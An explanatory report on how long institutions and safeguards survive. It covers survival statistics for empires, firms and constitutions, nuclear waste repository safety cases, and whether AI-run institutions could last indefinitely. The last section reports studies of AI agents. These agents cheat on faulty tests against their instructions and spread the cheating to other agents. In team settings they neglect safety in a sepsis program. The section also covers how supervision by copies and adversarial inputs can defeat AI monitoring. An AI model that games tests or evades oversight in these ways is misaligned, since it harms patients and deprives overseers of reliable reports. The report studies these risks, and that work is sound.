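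The Dujiangyan waterworks in Sichuan have irrigated the plain around Chengdu since about 256 BC. Their builders split the Min River with a long levee instead of damming it, cut a channel through a hill to carry water to the fields, and left a low spillway that returned floodwater and silt to the main river. For most of the system's history, workers made the levee from bamboo baskets full of stones. The baskets rotted, so workers replaced damaged ones every winter, when they also dredged the channel. A flood wrecked the levee in 1933, and engineers rebuilt it with modern materials.

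Little of Dujiangyan's original structure remains apart from the channel through the rock. The system outlived many of the states responsible for it because its parts were cheap to replace, damage was easy to see, and farmers needed the water whichever dynasty was in power. The great dam at Marib in Yemen also lasted more than a thousand years with repeated repairs. After it broke in the late sixth century AD, nobody rebuilt it, and the farmland that depended on it was abandoned to the desert.

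### What the survivors can tell us

Famous examples of long life are subject to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose a thousand institutions fail at the rate Ciliberti found for empires. After 2,000 years, about one will be left. Someone who studied only that one and applied the 3/t rule would conclude its failure rate was below 0.15% per year, less than half the true figure. The rule works only if the observer chooses the institution before knowing how long it will last.

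Some empires can last far longer than average by luck alone. Among 168 empires with a constant failure rate and an average life of 298 years, the longest-lived should last about 1,700 years. The longest-lived empires on record, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, each lasted around 2,000 years, which is somewhat longer than expected but doesn't require a special kind of empire to explain it.

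The same bias can go unnoticed in a database. In the records that Daepp and colleagues used, no company already trading in 1950 disappeared within the next 19 years, almost certainly because the compilers had left out firms that failed early. The researchers repeated their analysis with data from 1975 onwards and got a similar rate, 5.1%.

Old Japanese firms illustrate the opposite error, applying a failure rate to the wrong group. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies failed at 10% per year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. But in 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old in 41 countries, over half of them in Japan. The 10% rate was too high because it was close to the estimate that left out censored firms. Even at 5.8%, though, only about 900 of 100 million companies would last 200 years, and far fewer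 than 100 million existed two centuries ago. Many of the old firms are family businesses, such as inns and sake brewers, which differ from companies listed on a stock exchange.

Choosing the right comparison, or reference class, is just as hard for a new safeguard. An agency set up to guard against engineered pandemics might resemble a company, a constitution or a state, and the table gives it a 0.2% to 71% chance of lasting a century, depending on the choice. Over 10,000 years the choice matters much less, because every rate in the table implies almost no chance of survival. This assumes the rates stay constant far beyond any observed age.

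### When age predicts further life

Lindy's law is a reason to expect very old institutions to do better. The name comes from an observation about television comedians, according to *Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot turned the observation into a formal rule, and the writer Nassim Taleb extended it to human projects in general. In Taleb's words, "every year that passes without extinction doubles the additional life expectancy". Taken literally, this would multiply an institution's expected remaining life a thousandfold in ten years, which is a much stronger claim than the usual version described earlier.

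That version requires the failure rate to fall in inverse proportion to age. This can happen if each member of a group becomes sturdier, or through mixing, as in the earlier example of good and poor vaults. If the members' constant rates follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like or steadily falling curve), the average rate among survivors of age t is

a / (b + t)

where a and b are constants that describe the spread of rates. Once t is much larger than b, this is nearly proportional to 1/t.

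The data give little support to Lindy's law, which predicts that the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to age. The rate stays roughly constant for companies and empires, and for premodern states it rises before it levels off. For constitutions, it falls from 2.7% at age 15 to a reported 2% or so at age 50, but the law predicts a fall to 0.8%. Dams fit the law better, at least in their first decades.

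The levelling-off among old states may result from mixing. Human death rates also rise more slowly at very high ages, and *Decelerating Mortality Rates in Older Ages and its Prospects through Lee-Carter Approach* describes one explanation, that frailer people have already died. Individual states could likewise keep growing more fragile while the average risk among survivors stayed level. Mixing always pushes the average down, so it cannot explain the earlier rise. The rise is therefore better evidence of real ageing, provided that missing records of short-lived states did not create it.

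Past success can also be a poor guide to the future when the world changes. Noahpinion (2014) suggests that countries keep institutions suited to their original problems even after new ones arise. The Qing dynasty was good at conquering the nomads of Central Asia, but it collapsed when its main threat became industrial, seafaring empires.

Even if Lindy's law held, old institutions would still be too likely to fail. Under the version used earlier, in which expected remaining life equals present age, a 2,000-year-old institution such as the Catholic Church would have about a 3% chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

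### Humanity's own record

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, longer than any institution or structure it has built. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If the risk were one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 per year, the chance would be 10%, so the true risk is probably below one in 87,000. Using the longer history of the genus *Homo*, they concluded that the yearly risk is likely below one in 870,000.

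These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far smaller. The limit from *Homo sapiens* alone allows up to an 11% chance of natural extinction over 10,000 years, while the limit from the genus allows about 1%, close to the one-in-a-million target. Survivorship bias could affect these limits for the same reason as in the collider study, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the effect is probably small. They also point out that their limits agree with the extinction rates of other mammals.

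Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is reassuring about natural hazards such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, including those nobody has identified, but not about nuclear war or engineered pathogens. Humans also survived as scattered groups that could replace one another's losses. No government, language or set of rules lasted for more than a small part of that time, so the record provides almost no evidence of how long an institution can keep its aims.

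### Institutions whose members do not die

Forethought argues that the instability of past states is weak evidence about institutions run by AI. It lists four common causes of change: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems need not age, and if they replaced soldiers and officials, a regime could survive without human supporters who might turn against it. At technological maturity, when every major technology exists, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power.

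A failure rate does apply only while its causes do, but the evidence that ageing is a major cause is mixed. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate for more than two thousand years, with half over within ten years. If old age had ended most reigns, the rate should have risen the longer an emperor ruled. But Sandberg's estimate and the study of emperors both concern how long rulers stay in power. A new ruler can change a state's aims without bringing the state down, so ageing may matter more for lock-in than they suggest.

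Most institutions have ways to outlast their members. A company can replace all its staff, and old Japanese family firms often adopted an adult heir when no son was suitable. Still, about 6% of companies disappear each year, mainly through acquisition.

Even if an institution removed some causes of failure, the remaining ones would limit its reliability. An institution that started with the failure rate of empires would have to eliminate about 99.97% of the risk to reach one in a million per year. If Forethought's four causes accounted for 99% of the risk and AI removed them completely, the remaining 1% would still give a failure rate of about one in 30,000 per year, and a 29% chance of failure within 10,000 years. Forethought says that its list isn't exhaustive, and an institution run by AI could fail in ways that no earlier institution has, for example because all its members share a flaw.

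## Safety assessments of nuclear waste repositories

Spent reactor fuel and plutonium waste stay dangerous for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. No government can promise to guard a site for even 10,000 years, so planners try to design repositories that will stay safe without anyone in charge. Before a country buries the waste permanently, its regulator requires a safety assessment, a quantified argument about how much radioactivity could reach people while the waste remains dangerous.

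### Limits for up to a million years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico has taken plutonium-contaminated waste from American weapons factories since 1999 and stores it in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after closure. EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1993) requires the chance of exceeding a set quantity to be below one in ten, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity to be below one in 1,000. For plutonium, CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 191* gives the quantity as 100 curies per unit of waste. WIPP's unit is a million curies, so the limit is one ten-thousandth of the radioactivity buried.

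The US government planned a repository for spent fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but stopped funding it and never built it. The site's first safety standard covered 10,000 years. EPA explains that a federal court rejected that period in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised setting a limit for the time of greatest risk, however late it came. The revised rule, set out in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), covers a million years.

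The table gives doses in millisieverts (mSv). People receive about 2.4 mSv a year on average from natural sources.

| Repository | Period after closure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| WIPP | 10,000 years | The two release limits above |
| Yucca Mountain | First 10,000 years | 0.15 mSv per year |
| Yucca Mountain | 10,000 to 1 million years | 1 mSv per year |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Up to 1 million years | One-in-a-million yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm, or about 0.014 mSv |
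| Olkiluoto, Finland | First several thousand years | 0.1 mSv per year |
| Olkiluoto, Finland | Later | A cap on the yearly release of each radioactive substance |

Finland switches to limits on releases because nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat after that time. All these limits concern harm, so a repository can meet them even if some of its barriers fail, as long as little radioactive material escapes.

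Under the Yucca Mountain rule, analysts leave out any event with less than a one-in-100-million chance per year. Over 10,000 years that is a one-in-10,000 chance, which is also the cut-off in the WIPP guidance, according to CustomsMobile. Over a million years, an event just below the cut-off has a 1% chance of happening, and with a hundred unrelated events like it, the chance of at least one is 63%. The cut-off is almost 900 times stricter than aviation's limit of one in a billion hours, but both apply to one hazard at a time.

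### How analysts build an assessment

Analysts begin with a long list of features, events and processes that could affect the repository's safety, such as a crack in the rock (a feature), an earthquake (an event) or corrosion (a process). They exclude those that are too unlikely or too minor, giving their reasons, and combine the rest into scenarios. In one scenario the repository develops as expected through several ice ages. In others an earthquake shears a canister, or somebody drills a well into the waste.

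For each scenario, computer models follow water to the waste and radioactive material back through the rock to wells and crops. Many inputs are uncertain, so the analysts run the models hundreds of times with values drawn from plausible ranges. They then weight the results by the scenarios' probabilities and compare the total with the limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an earthquake has broken a canister by some future date, and that the leak would give the most exposed person 1 mSv a year. Sweden counts a 7.3% chance of serious harm per sievert, so the risk is

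0.01 × 0.001 × 0.073 = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year

which is just inside the Swedish limit.

The rule reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network requires WIPP's analysts to make enough runs to be 95% sure that the worst one is among the worst 1% of all possible results. Since 0.99ⁿ has to be below 0.05, they need at least 299 runs, and they use 300. This is the 3/t rule again, applied to a model. More runs would show more accurately what the model implies, but would never reveal a process that the analysts had left out, which is the kind of error Ord and colleagues warned about in calculations of tiny risks.

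In its rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency states that proof of a repository's future performance "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", and asks for a "reasonable expectation" instead.

### Copper, clay and rock

The EPA requires both engineered and natural barriers. KBS-3, the Finnish and Swedish design, is the best-developed example. Workers will seal spent fuel in a cast-iron insert inside a copper shell five centimetres thick, surround each canister with bentonite clay, and place it in a hole in crystalline rock 400 to 500 metres down. The iron bears the pressure and the copper resists corrosion. The clay swells when wet, so water can hardly flow through it, and the rock keeps the canister away from people and oxygen. If a canister leaks, the fuel will still dissolve very slowly because it is a ceramic.

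The barriers use different materials and work on different principles, but they are not independent. The clay keeps out sulphide, which corrodes the copper. If fresh meltwater from a future ice sheet washed the clay away, groundwater would bring sulphide to the copper much faster. Safety assessments model this chain of failures explicitly rather than simply multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities.

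In its 2011 safety case, the Swedish waste company SKB calculated that, in its central case, corrosion would breach an average of fewer than one of the 6,000 canisters in a million years, a failure rate below one in six billion per canister-year. Testing could not confirm this rate, because by the 3/t rule all 6,000 canisters would have to last three million years without a failure. The figure depends instead on SKB's account of copper chemistry, which some chemists dispute.

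According to standard thermodynamics, copper hardly reacts with pure water that contains no oxygen. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist of KTH in Stockholm reported that it did react and gave off hydrogen, and he and colleagues later published further experiments. To last a million years, the copper must lose no more than 50 nanometres per year on average. At 1,000 nanometres per year, it would be gone in 50,000 years. SKB paid for repeat experiments at Uppsala University, which found no lasting corrosion of the kind Hultquist described.

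In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government to refuse permission unless SKB produced more evidence on the canister. The court was worried about the disputed reaction, pitting by sulphide, cracking, embrittlement and the effects of radiation. The nuclear regulator was satisfied with the evidence, and the government approved the project in 2022. Energy Monitor reports that the environmental group MKG still cited the KTH research when it appealed against a later permit.

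After the repeat experiments, SKB has the stronger case on pure water. The dispute still matters because every canister has the same copper shell, so a mistake about copper would be a common-cause failure affecting all of them, and adding canisters would not help. Protection would then depend on the fuel, the clay and the rock. SKB calculated that if all the canisters leaked from the start, doses would be roughly comparable to natural background radiation. That would be far above the Swedish limit but a long way from a catastrophe, provided that SKB's models of the other barriers are right.

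### The two repositories in late 2026

Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository on 22 October 2026, as reported in eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The repository, Onkalo, is at Olkiluoto on the west coast and may take 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. It is not yet in use. The nuclear regulator, STUK, still has to inspect it, and the operator, Posiva, has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Workers will place canisters until the 2120s, then fill and seal the tunnels.

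STUK, the Finnish regulator, took more than four years to review Posiva's repository. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* quotes STUK as saying that it had found uncertainties whose effects on long-term safety still needed analysis. In August 2026 STUK concluded that the repository met the requirements, but it proposed an early update of the long-term safety case (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, 2026). Posiva now has to deliver that update within ten years. The safety case will therefore keep changing while people can still act on it, for instance by changing how they place later canisters.

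Sweden is at least ten years behind. Its Supreme Court let the environmental permit for Forsmark stand in October 2025, according to the local municipality's report *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (Östhammars kommun, 2026). The municipality also reports that by June 2026 SKB had begun only surface works, and the regulator had yet to approve the safety report required before any work in the rock. SKB hopes to start blasting in 2027 and plans to hold about 12,000 tonnes of fuel at Forsmark.

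### Checking models against old rocks

Laboratory tests last for years or decades, so geologists look for natural sites where similar processes have run for much longer. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo in Gabon contained slightly less uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, than normal. Some of it had undergone fission about two billion years ago, when groundwater seeping through rich ore started natural reactors that ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The plutonium they produced hardly moved before it decayed. Many other waste products also stayed close by, but much of the caesium, strontium and iodine escaped. This broadly matches what chemists expect of buried fuel.

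Other sites are closer to the Nordic design. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a uranium deposit about 1.3 billion years old lies some 430 metres down under a layer of clay and has left no trace of radioactivity at the surface. In Devon, thin plates of natural copper have survived in mudstone for over 170 million years, though corrosion has reduced their thickness.

Analogues can test a model as well as illustrate it. Before showing modellers the measurements from Poços de Caldas in Brazil, researchers gave them the groundwater's chemistry and asked them to predict how much uranium, thorium and other elements it would hold. The predictions were mostly too high, which errs on the safe side.

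Natural deposits that have survived cannot supply a failure rate because of survivorship bias: nobody knows how many others dissolved without trace. They are good evidence that a process can be extremely slow under the right conditions, but assessors still have to show that their own site has those conditions and will keep them.

### The 2014 drum rupture

On 14 February 2014, fifteen years after the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) opened, a drum of waste burst underground. Filters caught most of the plutonium and americium it released, but a little leaked past them to the surface. Twenty-two workers had slight internal contamination. The plant put no more waste underground for almost three years, and took no new shipments for more than three.

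The drum came from Los Alamos National Laboratory and contained nitrate salts, which help other materials burn. Packers were supposed to soak up the liquid with an inorganic absorbent, but the written procedure called for an organic one, and they used cat litter made from wheat. The mixture slowly heated until the drum ruptured. Los Alamos had packed hundreds of drums by the same procedure.

WIPP's earlier safety analysis assumed that every drum met the plant's acceptance rules, which banned reactive mixtures. It therefore treated a violent reaction inside a drum as something the rules prevented. Like Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX, this one came before any calculation of probabilities.

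The 10,000-year assessment begins only once workers have sealed the shafts, so the accident doesn't contradict it. But the assessment depends on knowing what is in the drums, and the paperwork for the drum involved in the accident was wrong within months of its packing.

### When nobody remembers the site

The EPA tells operators to guard a closed site for as long as practicable, but safety assessments may include the effects of guards, monitoring and repairs for only the first 100 years. That limit is cautious for a strong state, but it is reasonable for a calculation covering 10,000 years, given the survival rates of past institutions.

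Safety assessments include the possibility that people will dig into a repository without knowing it is there. At Yucca Mountain, analysts had to assume that a crew drilling for water would bore through a degraded waste package. They also had to hold technology and society constant, and assume that future residents would eat what people in nearby Amargosa Valley eat now. These assumptions are meant to limit speculation rather than predict the future. They stop applicants from assuming that future medicine will have cured cancer, and critics from imagining whatever society would fare worst.

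The drilling rate assumed for WIPP has changed more than the site's geology. The site is in an oil and gas region, although EPA discourages putting repositories in such regions unless their other advantages make up for it. Analysts have to project the average drilling rate of the past century over the next 10,000 years. The projection was about 47 holes per square kilometre in 1996 and about 99 by 2019, after an oil boom.

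Attempts to warn future people have produced strange proposals. In the 1980s the linguist Thomas Sebeok suggested an "atomic priesthood" that would pass on the warning through ritual and legend. Panels advising on WIPP in the early 1990s considered fields of giant stone spikes, and recommended increasingly detailed messages in several languages, with drawings of frightened faces. The plan that followed includes a large earth bank, granite pillars and buried copies of the warning. Future readers might not understand the warning, just as scholars could not read hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone was found, or they might not believe it. Curses on Egyptian tombs did not keep robbers out, and a huge monument could suggest treasure.

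The Department of Energy, which runs WIPP, asked to assume that markers and records would prevent 99% of drilling for several centuries after the guards left. EPA refused, so the safety case cannot assume that they will prevent any drilling, although markers are still compulsory. Finland relies more on archives, and its licence requires Posiva to preserve essential records for the state, which will take over responsibility after closure.

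### Why a passive barrier is an easier case

A good assessment can support the claim that doses will stay below the limit if analysts have found the important processes and the site behaves within the ranges they studied. It can also show which barriers matter most and how bad the consequences would be if one failed. It can't give a reliable probability that the whole argument is right, and the million-year results are better read as a test of the design than as a prediction.

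Even this much depends on advantages that a passive barrier has over an active safeguard, which has to detect a threat and respond to it. One advantage is that the danger shrinks by itself. Plutonium-239 loses half its atoms every 24,100 years. If a barrier has a constant one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, it will certainly fail eventually, but on average only about 3% of the plutonium will be left when it does. Safeguards against war or engineered disease face threats that don't shrink by themselves and may grow as technology improves.

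Leaks from a repository are also usually slow and partial. If one canister in a thousand fails, the others still hold their fuel, and rock and clay delay what escapes. By contrast, an active safeguard may fail completely if it misses the one emergency it was built for. It also needs power, working sensors and correct decisions, all of which must stay available through long uneventful periods.

Copper and clay barriers work passively, without interpreting information, and they have to withstand groundwater rather than an adversary looking for weak points. Safety assessments generally leave out people who knowingly dig up waste, on the principle that those people are responsible for the result, but a safeguard against deliberate attack would have to account for them. Geologists can also examine copper that has lain in mudstone for 170 million years, whereas no alarm system has been running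 for even a thousand.

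## Whether AI-run safeguards could last for cosmic timescales

Passive barriers such as copper and clay can't enforce a ban on weapons. That takes an active safeguard, which somebody has to run, and Forethought argues that AI could do this far more reliably than people. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal, such as enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

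### The argument in steps

An institution would first store its goal exactly. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about new technologies. The institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Error correction would keep the stored mind unchanged, and copies in many places would let it survive any local disaster.

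AI systems would then do all the essential work, from commanding the military to producing energy, which would remove the risks from ageing leaders and disloyal supporters. But the AI systems' goals would have to match the institution's, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Forethought thinks the institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's AI companies do, because it would need AI of only about human ability and, without competitors, could use slow and expensive ways of checking its systems.

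To stop goals from drifting, the institution would often reset its AI systems to states it had already tested. Copies with less exposure to new information would supervise the others, and many copies would vote on important decisions.

Finally, the institution would need uncontested military and economic power to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space without permission. Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. After an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until sunlight returned.

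Forethought calls its arguments about storage and dominance solid, but is less sure about alignment and drift. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but says it cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. It is most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since this would not require any technological progress. Leaving aside alien civilisations, it thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. It allows that powerful aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or physical events that disrupt the whole universe could end this stability.

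The 20% is the chance that somebody could build an institution that was very likely to last a trillion years, not the chance that any institution will last that long. A 99% chance of lasting a trillion years requires an average failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ per year. Forethought doesn't estimate such a rate, but goes through the known causes of failure and argues that an institution could remove each one. The 20% is therefore best read as the chance that no fatal cause would remain, and it depends on whether the list of causes is complete.

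### Goals that change without an error

Error correction ensures that a computer stores the right data and runs its program correctly. It doesn't help if an AI changes its goals because of something it learned while running exactly as designed. If every copy learned the same thing and changed in the same way, comparing the copies wouldn't reveal the change.

Forethought accepts that an AI's goals could drift. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can alter all of these. If AI systems work similarly, learning about the world could shift their goals too. Goals also depend on concepts that may change. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons will eventually meet inventions the founders never imagined, and will have to decide which count as weapons. Even if each decision is reasonable, a thousand years of them could take the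 ban far from its original purpose.

The institution could look for drift by restarting several copies of the original AI and giving each a different summary of the same dilemma, with the arguments in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, something had probably gone wrong. The institution could then choose a safe but second-best option and keep its AI systems away from that subject in future. This test would miss a change that every copy makes however the evidence is presented.

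The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members but often change their values, and that software never dies but "consistently rots". He also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning cannot change. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that as programmers adapt software to new needs, its parts become more interdependent, and changes eventually become so expensive that people replace the whole system. He fears that global government could decay in the same way, and it would be a single point of failure.

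Hanson's comparison applies to an institution that keeps adapting. An exact copy in storage does not rot, but it becomes less useful as the world changes. Forethought's plan can therefore preserve the founders' AI, but the institution must still choose between systems that adapt and may drift, and fixed systems that may become obsolete.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An AI's behaviour can change greatly while its stored program stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, but agents could report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of one another's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with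 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Suppose five agents vote on whether to cheat, and each independently favours cheating 7% of the time. A majority will favour cheating in about 0.3% of votes. If all five have seen a cheat accepted and each favours cheating 94% of the time, a majority will favour it in 99.8% of votes.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When the record didn't mark cheats as accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

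Forethought argues that error correction would keep accidental computer viruses from evolving, because biological viruses depend on copying errors. It expects supervision and testing to catch other faults that copy themselves. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread without any copying errors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

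The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. By the 3/t rule, its true rate of cheating in that situation could still be as high as 3.6%. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

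In Forethought's plan, copies of the original AI discuss difficult decisions with one another. Collecting each copy's vote before the discussion would stop one copy's mistake from influencing the rest, but it would not remove any flaw that they all started with.

### Resets to a tested state

Frequent resets limit how long random drift can last. Suppose experience changes an AI's goals once in 1,000 years of running, on average. If the institution resets the AI every day, it will have the wrong goals about 1/730,000 of the time. Resets help much less if the AI has to learn some fact to do its job and that fact always changes its goals. If it learns the fact at midday each day, it will have the wrong goals half the time.

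Vaid's experiments give some evidence that resets work. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Resets removed most of the acquired habit, but they did not reduce cheating among agents that had seen no example, about a third of which cheated with or without a reset.

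The philosopher William MacAskill describes a more ambitious kind of reset in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An AGI enforces a constitution, and the institution periodically reloads the original AGI to check that later versions still follow it. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. But if the original AGI had misunderstood the constitution, it would approve the same misunderstanding at every check.

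Resets also erase what an AI has learned, so it can fall for the same attack again. To prevent this, the institution has to keep some records and give them to each fresh copy, but those records could pass on a bad habit along with the useful knowledge. Forethought adds that constantly resetting and testing AI systems could be seriously wrong if they can suffer or have interests of their own.

### Supervision by copies

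In Forethought's plan, an AI researcher might spend years on a problem while copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem approved each new design. The copies would only have to prevent catastrophic actions, not judge every detail. They could also test the researcher in simulated emergencies. Because the copies would be at least as capable as the researcher, they should notice any clue that might reveal the test.

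Forethought acknowledges a gap in this defence. An AI might behave badly only when it sees an input that testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. The AI could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them could be practically impossible for the testers. Forethought suggests supervising an AI especially closely when it receives such an input, and examining its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. It thinks an institution willing to pay for this could probably develop AI transparent enough, but isn't certain.

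A supervisor that is a copy of the AI it checks is also likely to share its blind spots. Suppose an AI makes one critical decision a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and its supervisor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that a mistake gets through within 10,000 years is 1%. If a tenth of the AI's mistakes come from a blind spot that the supervisor shares, the chance is about 64%. Adding more supervisors of the same kind would barely reduce that chance.

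Agents in a team may also leave problems for others to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs low, and could not achieve both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for team-written programs than for those written by single agents.

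The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two groups. That figure may overstate their importance, because the AI that classified the agents' behaviour knew how each program had performed. It did have to support its judgements with quotations. The explanation worked less well on a second task, recommending news articles.

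Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written statement of its safety goals. This fits Sagan's warning that guards relax when they expect someone else to catch a problem. But if a civilisation's safeguard relies on one agent, that agent becomes a single point of failure. Forethought sees the same problem in having one central AI interpret the institution's goals, and suggests using several that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on their conclusions.

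### Attacks on a shared weakness

Random faults rarely affect every copy at once, but an attacker can search for a fault that does. Suppose one message in a trillion would make every copy of an AI disobey its instructions. The institution might never receive such a message by chance, but an attacker who tried a million messages a second on a stolen copy would find one in about 12 days on average.

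Forethought argues that a dominant institution could stop anyone from becoming a serious attacker, if necessary by assigning an AI to watch each person. It cites a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power similar to a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. Forethought expects computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer, and thinks that far less surveillance would probably be enough. Its main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. The institution might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, since its supervisors might not understand what such a system was doing.

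Hanson questions whether any institution would become dominant. He can easily imagine a world of many immortal AI systems that compete with one another. The only route to world domination he finds plausible is a single AI that rapidly improves itself far beyond everyone else, and he thinks this is unlikely. Even then, he expects it to face alien rivals in roughly a billion years. Hanson is disputing a prediction, whereas Forethought claims only that lock-in would be feasible if most of the world's major powers agreed to it. MacAskill does predict that one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than the rest, but he adds that countries could also lock in their own institutions separately or bind one another through treaties that AI enforces.

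### Whether the failure rate could keep falling

An institution wouldn't have to be extremely reliable from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to keep power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The table assumes that each extension has the same chance of success.

| Chance that each extension succeeds | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a billion years | Chance of lasting a trillion years |
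|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 76% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Lasting a trillion years takes only 37 extensions, so long-term stability is much easier to achieve this way than with a constant failure rate. But the failure rate has to halve with each extension, eventually reaching about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year in the 99% case. The rate falls in inverse proportion to age, as under Lindy's law, so the institution would still be certain to fail eventually.

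Forethought expects the institution to improve by learning from its mistakes. Suppose near misses begin at one per century and disasters at one per 1,000 years, and that after each near miss the institution finds a fix that halves both rates. It then has about a 54% chance of lasting 10,000 years and an 11% chance of lasting a billion. Without the fixes, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 0.005%. The fixes make dangerous events rarer, but each event still has a one-in-eleven chance of being a disaster instead of a near miss. To last indefinitely, the institution also has to keep increasing the share of dangerous events it can survive.

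Another option for an institution that fears drift is to halt technological progress and forbid research into unsettling philosophical questions. Its AI systems would then seldom encounter anything new, and nobody would invent new weapons. This could work for a very long time if the failure rate was already tiny, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, halting progress also stops the rate from falling. An institution that halted progress before it could settle space would last at most until the Sun destroys the Earth in seven or eight billion years.

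The institution could reduce the number of shared flaws by using AI systems with different designs and training. It could also require several of them to agree before any could act. But it would then have to align every design instead of just one, and models from different companies already share many mistakes. Forethought mostly suggests giving copies different information and experience, which protects against misleading evidence but much less against flaws from training.

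Spreading through space would protect the institution against anything that could destroy a single planet. The distances would also slow the spread of bad behaviour, because messages between stars take years. But colonies that started with the same software would share its flaws.

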